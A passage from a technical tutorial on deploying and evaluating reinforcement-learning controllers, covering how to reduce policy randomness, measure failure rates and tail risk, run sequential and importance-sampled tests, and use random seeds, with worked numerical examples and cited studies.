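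Jang and colleagues suggest that randomness helped some agents escape repetitive loops or cope with situations that looked the same. They blame the losses on critics that overestimate the value of unlikely actions. In KungFuMaster, for example, the outcome of very unlikely actions at a temperature of 2 fell short of the critic's prediction by 10.7 points on average. This is weak evidence of a faulty critic. PPO's critic predicts the average result of the policy's actions, so a worse-than-average action should fall short of that prediction even if the critic is perfect. A trained PPO agent also doesn't use the critic to choose its actions.

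We can infer very little about physical control from these games. The agents chose from short lists of joystick moves, their scores didn't measure safety, and the only penalty for losing a life was lost points. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that continuous control and algorithms such as SAC remain untested. Their advice to tune the amount of randomness at deployment, using seeds kept aside for the purpose, is still sound.

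### Turning the randomness down

An engineer can reduce a trained policy's randomness without retraining it. One way is to lower the sampling temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Another is to drop the least likely actions, which leaves the proportions of the rest unchanged. For example, if a policy gives four actions probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, dropping the last action still leaves the first twice as likely as the second.

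| Method | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.93 |
| Drop the least likely action | 60.6% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78.6% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 0.02% | 0.58 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.01 |
| Most likely action | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If action 4 is the dangerous one, dropping it removes the danger and barely changes the entropy. At ten decisions a second, the original policy takes action 4 about once every ten seconds, and a temperature of 0.5 reduces this to about once every eight minutes. But if action 3 is the dangerous one, dropping action 4 slightly increases the danger. Neither method depends on which actions are dangerous, so neither can replace a permitted action set.

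For a Gaussian policy, a sampling temperature of T multiplies the standard deviation by √T, so a temperature of 0.25 halves it. Narrowing the distribution makes the controller safer only if the centre of the distribution is safe. In the earlier example of the car at 41 m, the average braking is slightly too weak, so halving the standard deviation raises the chance of drawing a fatal action from 57% to 63%.

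### Why the average of two good actions can be a bad one

The mean action and the most likely action are the same for a Gaussian policy but can differ greatly for others. Suppose a robot has to pass a pillar and its policy steers sharply left (−1) or sharply right (+1) with equal probability. Either turn avoids the pillar, but the mean action is 0, which drives the robot straight into it. With a 70% chance of left and 30% of right, the mean is −0.4, which still causes a collision if the pillar blocks every course between −0.5 and 0.5.

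Taking the most likely action avoids this as long as the robot sticks to one side. If the two sides are almost equally likely, small sensor errors can flip its choice from one step to the next. Sampling a new action at every step has the same weakness. Suppose the robot has 20 steps before it reaches the pillar, moves 10 cm sideways in each, and has to end up at least 1 m off centre. If it tosses a coin at every step to choose left or right, it clears the pillar in only about 4% of runs. A policy that took the robot's position into account would do better by favouring the side the robot had already drifted towards. The simplest remedy is to toss the coin once and keep to the result, which takes the robot 2 m to one side every time.

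*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a simulated navigation task with four valid routes. A deterministic policy trained on examples of all four sometimes reached the target but often got stuck near an obstacle.

Using the mean action often does little harm in practice. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues tested this in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) on flow policies, which turn a random vector step by step into a short sequence of movements. The starting vector is the policy's only source of randomness. They compared drawing a new random vector each time, starting from a vector of zeros, and averaging the actions produced from 64 random vectors.

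| Simulated task | Random vector | Zero vector | Mean action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen tasks | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hanging a tool | 80% | 78% | 76% |

The mean did slightly worse each time but never failed badly. Pan and colleagues examined the actions that the policies proposed in ambiguous positions, such as when the robot could go round either side of the block, and found a single cluster each time. They suspect that demonstrations are so sparse that the robot rarely sees two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. However, when they gave a policy data with two real alternatives, the version trained to predict the average ended up between them. An engineer can therefore check for this problem in advance by sampling many actions in the same situation and seeing whether they form separate groups.

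Their other experiments support using randomness in training and removing it afterwards. They built a policy that computes its action in two steps, with noise added to the second step during training and no noise when the policy is in use. On ten long household tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a flow policy and 78.0% for a policy trained without noise to predict the average action.

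### Robots with fixed or selective noise

The noise can also be held constant at a value other than zero. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) searched for a single noise vector that works better than fresh random ones. They drew candidate vectors, ran the unchanged policy with each one for several episodes, and kept the vector with the best results. With a deterministic sampling method, the robot then always responds to the same observation in the same way.

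A fixed vector beat fresh noise on 46 of 51 tasks. The table shows the results on a real robot arm, measured on episodes not used in the search.

| Task | Fresh noise | Chosen fixed vector | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 80% | 98% | 50 |
| Assembling a piston | 60% | 88% | 25 |
| Picking up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 |
| Pushing a cup | 40% | 100% | 10 |

The gains come partly from removing the randomness and partly from choosing a good noise vector. In the search for a vector for the block task, one candidate succeeded only 2 times in 50. A robot that fails with fresh noise may succeed at the next attempt, but with this vector it would have failed almost every time. In a simulated task of moving a can, only 2.5% of 200 random vectors did better than fresh noise. An engineer who fixes the noise without testing the result is more likely to make such a controller worse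 than better.

Patil and colleagues measured success from new starting positions, which doesn't show how well a fixed vector works after a push or a sensor fault. The method is also limited to behaviour the original policy could already produce.

Jia and colleagues keep the noise only where the robot has a real choice. Their policy starts from

(1 − w) × recent actions + w × random noise,

where a small network sets w between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the action. During training, the program finds moments when the demonstrators had been moving in similar ways and measures how much their next actions differed. It penalises starting points that vary less than this, so w has to be large at a fork. Elsewhere nothing holds w up, and the rest of the training objective pulls it towards zero.

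On four real-robot tasks, the new policy's average success rate was 16.67% higher than an ordinary flow policy's, and it computed an action in about 5 milliseconds instead of 28. At least two of the tasks had only ten trials per policy. The new policy also starts from recent actions and has extra training terms, so the improvement isn't due to the reduced noise alone. It still kept a good balance between alternatives, such as picking up a cup by its rim or its handle, so noise at the points where the alternatives diverge was enough to preserve them.

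### Reducing randomness step by step

The best amount of randomness varies a lot between tasks, so an engineer should lower it gradually and look for the point where failures start to rise.

1. Keep any hard limits on actions in place, and define failure separately from a low return.
2. Choose a series of settings, such as sampling temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, followed by the most likely action. For a policy with several good alternatives, include a version that picks one at the start of each run and keeps to it.
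3. Run every setting from the same starting states, first under normal conditions, then with disturbed actions, then with disturbed sensors. For the car, the disturbances could include brakes that deliver 10% less than the command and a speed reading that is 1 m/s too low.
4. Count the failures, the completed tasks and the runs in which the controller gets stuck.
5. Move on to the next setting only if failures haven't risen under any condition by more than chance would explain. If they have, return to the previous setting.
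6. Test the chosen setting again with new starting states and seeds, because the best of several results is partly luck.

Suppose 1,000 runs in each condition produce the following numbers of failures.

| Setting | Normal conditions | Disturbed actions | Disturbed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 31 | 52 | 58 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 14 | 30 | 35 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 6 | 21 | 24 |
| Most likely action | 2 | 19 | 71 |

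An engineer who tested only under normal conditions would deploy the policy that always takes the most likely action. In the sensor test, this deterministic policy fails about three times as often as a temperature of 0.25 when readings are wrong, so the engineer should stop at 0.25 and find out why the deterministic policy fails more often. If the robot repeats the same few movements in the failed runs, it probably needs memory, and the engineer can try the deterministic policy again after adding some. If the robot wavers in front of obstacles, it needs to commit to one side.

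The engineer should run the early steps in a simulator, because they test the controller at its most random. The engineer can also test every setting there instead of stopping at the first rise. In KungFuMaster, comparing only temperature 1 with the most likely action would have led the engineer to choose the latter and miss the much better result at 0.1. If even the best setting fails too often, the engineer has to retrain the controller or restrict its permitted actions further.

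## How to measure the outcomes of one trained controller

After choosing how much randomness to keep, an engineer still has to measure how often the finished controller fails, and how badly. This takes many runs, because outcomes vary from run to run even when the controller is deterministic. The outcome distribution is the spread of returns, costs and failures over many runs of one fixed policy, and most published results give only its average.

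### What an average leaves out

In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully imagine a robot that cooks breakfast. Policy A makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. Policy B makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. If a superb breakfast scores 10 and burnt eggs score 0, policy A averages 8.5. Policy B would have the same average if it scored 8.5 every morning, but most people would prefer it.

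Flageat and colleagues propose measuring the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD) and subtracting it from the average to get a lower confidence bound (LCB):

MAD = median(|Rᵢ − median(R)|)

LCB = average return − k × MAD

Here Rᵢ is the return of rollout i, and k is the number of points of average return the user would give up to reduce the MAD by one point. With k = 0, the LCB is the ordinary average.

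Even for the breakfast robot, these measures don't separate the two policies. Policy A's median score is 10, and 85% of its mornings score exactly that, so its MAD is zero. Both policies therefore have an LCB of 8.5 whatever the value of k. The interquartile range, which the paper offers as an alternative, is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It is also zero, because the burnt breakfasts all lie below the 25th percentile. Both measures are designed to ignore outliers, which makes them steadier when there are few rollouts but also makes them miss rare accidents. The standard deviation does separate the policies (3.6 against 0), but it doesn't show whether the rare outcomes are unusually bad or unusually good.

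### Spread that remains when sampling stops

*Beyond Expected Return* shows how much outcomes can vary when the policy is deterministic. Flageat and colleagues trained controllers for two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah", with ten seeds per algorithm, and ran each trained policy 256 times. In separate experiments, they added noise to the actions, the starting state, the observations, the reward or the policy's parameters, using the same noise in training and testing.

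The study compared SAC and TD3 with evolution strategies, which try random changes to a policy's parameters and move towards those that raise the return. SAC's action sampling was switched off during the tests to make the comparison fair. The table shows typical results across seeds.

| Robot and noise | SAC, average return | SAC, MAD | TD3, MAD | Evolution, average return | Evolution, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
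| Ant, actions | 6,752 | 119 | 108 | 4,349 | 0.9 |
| Ant, starting state | 7,269 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 5,306 | 0.3 |
| Half-cheetah, actions | 4,701 | 210 | 139 | 2,213 | 182 |
| Half-cheetah, observations | 2,505 | 280 | 230 | 2,782 | 193 |

The study tested SAC only with sampling switched off, so none of the spread in its outcomes came from its own random draws. On the half-cheetah with noisy observations, half of the runs still ended at least 280 points from the median, which was 11% of the average return. On the ant with noisy actions, SAC's median absolute deviation (MAD) was more than 100 times that of evolution strategies, but less than 2% of SAC's average return. The study doesn't show how much more SAC's outcomes would have varied with sampling switched on.

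Whether the steadier policy is better depends on k. On the ant with noisy actions, evolution strategies overtake SAC once k exceeds about 20. The paper's table uses k = 2,000 for the ant, a value at which almost any spread looks disastrous. An engineer should therefore choose k before seeing the results, based on how much harm variation does in practice.

The study measured returns and didn't count accidents. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 77% chance of getting through 256 rollouts without failing, and a single failure would hardly change the MAD.

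### Failure probability, quantiles and the worst tenth

Suppose a delivery robot earns these returns in 20 test runs, sorted from worst to best:

−60, 10, 70, 74, 76, 78, 80, 81, 82, 84, 86, 87, 88, 89, 90, 91, 92, 93, 94, 95.

The controller hit a wall in the run that scored −60 and got stuck in the run that scored 10. If only collisions count as failures, the estimated failure probability is 1 in 20.

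The 10% quantile is the return that the worst 10% of runs fall at or below. Here that means two runs, so the quantile is 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average within that tail:

CVaR_q = E[R | R ≤ the q-quantile of R].

At q = 10%, it is the average of −60 and 10, which is −25. For costs, where higher numbers are worse, the same calculation uses the upper tail. The last column of the table shows what would change if the collision had been far worse and scored −1,060.

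| Measure | Actual runs | With the worse collision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 74 | 24 |
| Median | 85 | 85 |
| MAD | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Interquartile range | 14 | 14 |
| Failure probability | 5% | 5% |
| 10% quantile | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −25 | −525 |

Only the average and the CVaR change with how bad the collision was, and the CVaR changes ten times as much. The CVaR can't replace the failure count, because it depends on how the designer scored a failure. Testers should therefore detect failures from the recorded states rather than infer them from low returns.

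Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recommend measuring the spread of a fixed policy's outcomes with the interquartile range and the risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR). They prefer the interquartile range to the median absolute deviation (MAD) because it suits lopsided distributions better, and they add CVaR because the interquartile range leaves out the tails.

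Researchers trained five algorithms on standard simulated robots, 30 times per task, and rolled out each final policy 30 times for 1,000 steps. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but ranked relatively poorly on both measures for finished policies, which agrees with the results on the ant. However, the rankings give only the order of the algorithms, and 30 rollouts provide little information about rare events. The worst 10% is only three rollouts, and a policy that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of completing all 30 without failing.

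### What a test without failures proves

If a controller fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 100 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. A controller that failed more often than that would complete 100 runs without failing less than 5% of the time. The table gives exact upper bounds, including those for tests with one or two failures.

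| Independent runs | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Showing that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4,740. To be likely to pass, the controller has to fail much less often than the requirement allows. One that fails on average once in 3,000 runs has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

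The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,740 runs in the hope of passing. A controller with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run would pass the planned test 5% of the time, but almost 8% of the time if the extension is allowed. Each further extension raises the chance of passing an unsafe controller.

When a test produces failures, a two-sided interval shows how precisely it has measured the failure rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, uses the Wilson interval:

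[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten successes in ten trials give an interval from 72% to 100%.

In the earlier invented example of reducing randomness step by step, the policy that always took its most likely action failed twice in 1,000 normal runs, and the policy with a temperature of 0.25 failed six times. The Wilson intervals for their failure rates are 0.05–0.7% and 0.3–1.3%, and a difference this large would often arise by chance. With disturbed sensors, the difference between 71 and 24 failures was far too large to attribute to chance.

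### Runs that share a fault

All these bounds assume independent runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. For example, a camera knocked out of alignment in the morning affects every run that day.

Suppose a team does 100 runs a day for 30 days without a failure. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. But suppose failures come from a calibration error that occurs on one day in 20 and makes failure almost certain. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 days had the error, in which case the team would learn nothing about it. For faults that last all day, the sample size is 30, and the upper bound on the share of bad days is 9.5%. The team would learn more about such faults from 30 more days of ten runs each than from another 3,000 runs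 in the same month.

If the controller and the simulator are both deterministic, 3,000 runs from the same starting state will all have the same outcome. The tester has to draw new starting states and disturbances, and the conclusion applies only to the range they were drawn from.

### When the test conditions change

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation under the tested conditions. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, trained a two-armed robot to clean up a spill. The policy succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, like those in its training data, but in only 28% with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. The Wilson interval for the familiar objects is 67–89%, well above the success rate with the unfamiliar ones.

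Average results can also hide a decline in performance during a test. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) describe three hypothetical controllers with the same average return in a gradually changing environment. One stays steady, while another starts highest and ends lowest. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that rollout measures like those of Chan and colleagues are unlikely to reveal how well a policy performs under large changes.

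In the proposed test, the tester runs two copies of the trained controller under identical conditions and, halfway through, introduces a change for one of them. If the average return falls from 90 to 60 for that copy and from 90 to 88 for the other, the change lowered the return by 28 points. For a safety test, the tester can compare failure counts in the same way. The method measures the harm from changes the tester has thought of, but does not estimate how likely those changes are in use.

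### Comparing real robots with few trials

Thousands of runs are feasible in a simulator but rarely on hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, says about 100 real rollouts are needed to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points in the worst case. If two policies are tested in 20 trials each and their scores differ by 18 points, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better.

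*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is an example of careful measurement. A team at Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real-world trials in random order, without telling the operators which policy was in control. They tested each policy in 50 real-world trials per task and condition, and usually in 200 simulated ones. For each success rate, they reported a probability distribution, starting from the assumption that all rates were equally likely. Under that assumption, 50 trials without a failure would still leave a 5% chance that the true failure rate was above 5.7%.

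The study compared policies pretrained on many tasks and then tuned to one with policies trained on that task alone. The pretrained policies were clearly better on three of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and on ten under altered conditions, so testing only under normal conditions would have missed most of the benefit. On one task, turning a cup upside down, a pretrained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of its 200 runs, and in 89 runs the robot never left its starting position. The success rate alone would not have revealed this freezing, which needs a different remedy from dropping the cup.

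Sequential tests let the engineer stop trials early without invalidating the result. In STEP, a test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, the engineer sets the maximum number of trials and the accepted chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better. STEP then works out, for every possible pair of success counts, whether to stop or continue. It limits the chance of a false conclusion at each step so that the total stays within the accepted level.

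When two policies folded a towel successfully 56% and 92% of the time, STEP needed only 19 trials of each, instead of the planned 50, to determine which was better. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, 100 trials of each were not enough to determine this. The towel test repeated five starting positions ten times each, so it gives little evidence about other positions.

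Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to graded scores. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value X of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)],

where r_new and r_old are scores between 0 and 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, determines how strongly each pair counts. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineer can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, this takes eight pairs if the new policy scores 1 and the old one 0 every time.

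On tasks scored by partial completion, N-SCORE needed 598 simulated runs instead of 2,000 and 286 real ones instead of 500. But partial credit can favour the less safe robot, since one that completes 90% of its task and then drops a knife scores higher than one that stops safely halfway. A safety comparison should score each run 1 if it has no failure and 0 otherwise. Both tests still need independent trials, and they establish which policy is better, not whether either policy is safe enough.

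### Costs that approach the limit

When failures are too rare to count, a rise in costs that are still below the limit may give some warning. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea during training. It divides each run's total cost by the limit and records anything above the limit as 1. These values often cluster at 0 (no cost) and 1 (a violation), with the rest spread between them.

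The designer specifies an acceptable distribution of these values, called the reference. After each batch of runs, the program adds up three differences from it:

1. the shortfall in runs with no cost
2. the excess of runs over the limit
3. a mismatch score for the values in between, weighted by their share of the runs.

The mismatch score is a kernelised Stein discrepancy. It compares the observed costs with the slope of the reference's log-density, so the program doesn't have to estimate a density for the policy's own costs.

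Suppose that in the reference, 60% of runs have zero cost and 5% exceed the limit. In a batch of 32 runs, 16 have zero cost (50%) and four exceed the limit (12.5%), so the differences are 0.10 and 0.075. The program multiplies the total difference by a weight and adds the risk already present in the reference. If the result is above a threshold, the next update leaves out reward and only reduces cost.

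The table compares SteinGate with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits average cost, and with EVO, which models extreme costs directly. It shows the share of runs within the limit over the last fifth of training, and the average return of those runs. Each method had six seeds.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot to a goal, within limit | 25.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
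| Return of those runs | 19.2 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| Car to a goal, within limit | 25.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Return of those runs | 22.9 | 3.2 | 12.7 |

SteinGate kept costs down about as reliably as EVO while earning far more reward. The comparison with CPO is harder to interpret because CPO may have missed even its limit on average cost, given how frequent and sustained its violations were. The figures also combine results from many versions of each policy during training, so they don't measure one finished controller.

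SteinGate was tested on batches of 8 to 32 runs, which are too small to detect rare violations directly. If 1% of runs exceed the limit, a batch of 32 contains no violation 72% of the time. Any warning then has to come from costs below the limit, which helps only if near misses become more common before violations do. SteinGate also records every violation as 1, regardless of severity, so with the limit of 25 used in the main experiments, a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 2,600.

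The paper's safety theorem offers little protection at these batch sizes. It divides by a lower estimate of the total difference, which is the measured difference minus a margin for chance. With 32 runs and 95% confidence, the margin for the clusters at 0 and 1 alone is about 0.55, far more than the 0.175 in the example. Unless the measured costs differ greatly from the reference, the lower estimate is therefore zero and the theorem cannot be applied.

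An engineer can report the shares of a finished controller's runs that had no cost, a cost close to the limit, and a cost over it. The report should also give the original costs of the runs over the limit.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

A search for failures can quickly find faults that thousands of ordinary runs miss, but the rate at which it finds them isn't the controller's failure rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial automated-trucking system in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

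With ordinary random noise, 2,000 runs produced no collisions, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate for this scenario and noise model. Adaptive stress testing, which here used SAC to learn noise that caused collisions, produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method trained a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far and produced collisions in about 3% of 300 runs. The generative model found more varied and more likely failures, whereas adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern.

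These percentages describe the search methods. Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have braked in time. Avoiding four of the generative model's nine collisions would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of 7 m/s², and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner. The required braking exceeded that limit on average only 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier decision might have prevented some of the collisions they classed as unavoidable.

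Importance sampling can turn biased runs into an estimate of frequency. The tester makes dangerous events more common and then gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability under normal conditions / probability under the biased test.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

For example, suppose a stochastic controller coasts with probability 1% at each step, and the car crashes only if it coasts on three particular steps in a row. The crash probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. The tester raises the probability of coasting to 50% on those steps, so about 125 of 1,000 test runs crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, so the estimate is 0.125 × 0.000008, which is again one in a million. The estimate's typical error is about 8%. Ordinary testing would need about three million runs without a crash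 to show that the rate was below one in a million.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply this approach to events caused by an agent's own random actions. They alter a neural network's weights so that it produces the event more often, then correct for the change. They tested the method against independent estimates for more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. The models had up to 2.6 billion parameters, and the tests didn't involve a physical controller.

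Importance sampling can badly underestimate the risk if the biased test misses a type of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the biased distribution doesn't cover the original one well. In the coasting example, a tester who changed only those three steps could easily miss crashes that began elsewhere. A search that keeps finding the same collision is therefore a poor basis for an estimate. If the tester instead changes the probabilities at every step of a long run, the weights multiply along the run, as they do in SPoRt, and a few runs can determine almost the whole estimate.

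*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines biased sampling with an adaptive search of critical regions to bound the probability of failure when starting from a proposed set of safe states. An engineer can use this to check an estimated feasible region statistically when no exact calculation is available.

### A template for reporting the results

The engineer should report exactly what they tested, including whether the policy sampled its actions, how often it acted and how much observation history it used. *Physical AI* explains that changing the control rate or the observation history changes the system under test. The engineer should also write down what counts as failure before the first run and, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends, have someone else judge the outcomes. The table shows a completed report for an invented braking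 controller.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller | One trained policy, chosen before the test |
| Action-selection rule | Sampled ten times a second, with a filter that blocks forbidden actions |
| Sampling temperature | 0.25 |
| Normal test conditions | Random starts at 60–150 m and 10–20 m/s, with speed readings up to 1 m/s wrong |
| Definition of failure | Reaching the obstacle while still moving |
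| Number of rollouts | 3,000 independent runs, fixed in advance |
| Failures, with 95% interval | 2 of 3,000, or 0.07% (0.02–0.24%) |
| Other outcomes | 2,961 normal stops and 37 runs that stopped much too early |
| Tail costs | Impact speeds of 3 and 8 m/s, and an average of 3.7 m/s over the worst 0.1% of runs |
| Changed conditions | Brakes 10% weaker: 14 failures in 1,000 runs, or 1.4% (0.8–2.3%) |
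| Search for failures | 40 collisions in 300 deliberately difficult runs, not included in the failure rate |

The observed failure rate in this example is below one in 1,000, but the interval extends to 2.4 in 1,000, so the engineer can't yet claim that the controller meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs. With weaker brakes, the controller clearly doesn't meet that limit.

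## What random seeds can and cannot reproduce

A seed fixes a program's random draws, so an engineer can repeat a simulated run with the same chance events. This helps in investigating a single run and in comparing two controllers under the same conditions. Repeating a run doesn't show how often such runs happen, and sometimes the same seed doesn't reproduce the run exactly.

### Replaying an accident

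Suppose a stochastic braking controller hits an obstacle in one of 3,000 simulated runs. With the seed on record, the engineer can repeat the run, pause it a second before the crash, and see that the controller coasted on three steps in a row. Without the seed, it might take thousands more runs to see the same crash. Programmers use the same method to find bugs that appear only after a rare sequence of events. They can add checks to the program and rerun it, and the bug will appear at the same step as long as the checks don't draw random numbers.

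A repaired controller that no longer crashes on the old seed isn't necessarily safer. Once it takes one different action, the car is in a different state, and the remaining random draws come at different distances and speeds. The crash may disappear only because the unlucky draws now come when the car is further from the obstacle. The engineer should keep the old seed as a test, but measure the new failure rate on fresh seeds.

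On a real road, the random seed can't reproduce the wind or a wet patch. Together with the logged sensor readings, it can be used to replay the controller's decisions, but not the car's motion.

### Comparing two controllers under the same disturbances

Two controllers drive the same six simulated roads. The seed fixes each road's starting distance, grip and sensor errors. The table gives the controllers' returns, which are invented.

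| Seed | Controller A | Controller B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 65 | 3 |
| 2 | 85 | 87 | 2 |
| 3 | 71 | 75 | 4 |
| 4 | 94 | 95 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| 6 | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Average | 75 | 78 | 3 |
| Variance | 192 | 168 | 1.6 |

The roads that are hard for A are also hard for B, so subtracting the two scores removes the variation they share. The standard error of the paired difference (its typical error from chance) is √(1.6/6), or about 0.5 points. If the twelve runs had used twelve unrelated seeds, the standard error would be √(192/6 + 168/6), or about 7.7 points, and a gap of 3 points would be weak evidence of a real difference. To match the paired precision with unrelated seeds, the engineer would need 225 times as many runs, or 1,350 per controller.

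The general rule is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the benefit depends on how strongly the two scores rise and fall together. They are almost perfectly correlated here. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, pairing would reduce the number of runs to a fifth. If the conditions that hurt one controller helped the other, pairing would make the comparison noisier.

Pairing also helps when comparing failure counts. Suppose controller A fails on 12 of 1,000 seeds and controller B on 5. With unrelated seeds, two equally safe controllers would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time. If the seeds are shared and B's five failures all occur on seeds where A also fails, A alone fails on the other seven. If two equally safe controllers had seven seeds on which exactly one of them failed, it would be the same controller on all seven only 1.6% of the time.

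When two controllers are compared, both must receive the same disturbances at the same moments. Suppose a program uses one random number generator for everything, and a stochastic controller uses the first number for its action, leaving the second for the wind. A deterministic controller uses no random numbers, so the program uses the first number for the wind. The two controllers then face different winds from the first step, even though their seeds match. A shield that redraws forbidden actions can cause the same problem. Giving the environment its own generator solves it.

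### Separate seeds for training, the environment and action sampling

A full experiment needs at least three seeds.

| Seed | What it fixes | What an engineer learns by varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Initial network weights, data batches and exploration | How much the training method's results vary |
| Environment | Starting states, wind and sensor errors | How one trained policy copes with different conditions |
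| Action sampling | The finished policy's own draws | How much of the variation comes from the policy's randomness |

An engineer can take a run in which the car crashed, fix its environment seed and repeat it with 100 different action seeds. If the car crashes in three of them, the outcome on that road depends on the policy's random draws. If it crashes in all 100, the draws hardly matter on that road. Nagarajan and colleagues studied sources of randomness in training one at a time, whereas earlier work had measured their combined effect.

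*Let's Play Again* (2019) draws a similar line between the variation of one trained policy and the variation between policies trained with different seeds. A large number of rollouts measures only the former. If a researcher trains m policies and runs each one n times, the standard error of the overall average return is

√(σ²_training/m + σ²_rollout/(mn)),

where σ_training is the standard deviation between trained policies and σ_rollout is the standard deviation between runs of one policy. The table uses 300 and 400 points.

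| Trained policies | Rollouts of each | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 103 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 96 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 49 |

A hundred rollouts spread over ten policies measure the training method about three times as precisely as 1,000 rollouts of one policy. With only one policy, the researcher can't estimate σ_training, so the error of 300 remains hidden.

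If one trained policy completes 1,000 runs without failing, that is good evidence about that policy, but it counts as only one success for the training method. At 95% confidence, one success is compatible with a method that produces bad policies up to 95% of the time. Ten good policies out of ten would lower that bound to 26%. An engineer who will deploy the tested policy needs many runs of it, while one who plans to retrain for every new vehicle also needs to train and test many policies.

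### Choosing the best seed

If returns from repeated training runs are normally distributed with a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the best of ten will be about 3,770 on average. Reporting only that score makes the method look much better than it is, because training again with a new seed should give about 3,000 on average. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases contained a search for the best random seed.

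Training ten policies and deploying the best one is reasonable if the engineer retests it with new environment and action seeds. If all ten policies fail in 5% of runs and the engineer tests each one 20 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes all 20 tests, although none is safer than the others.

### How three papers changed practice

Many influential papers of the 2010s trained each algorithm five times or fewer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can mislead. They trained one algorithm ten times on the simulated half-cheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one division shows that such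 a difference is possible but not how common it is. The paper also criticised the practice of reporting only the best few runs.

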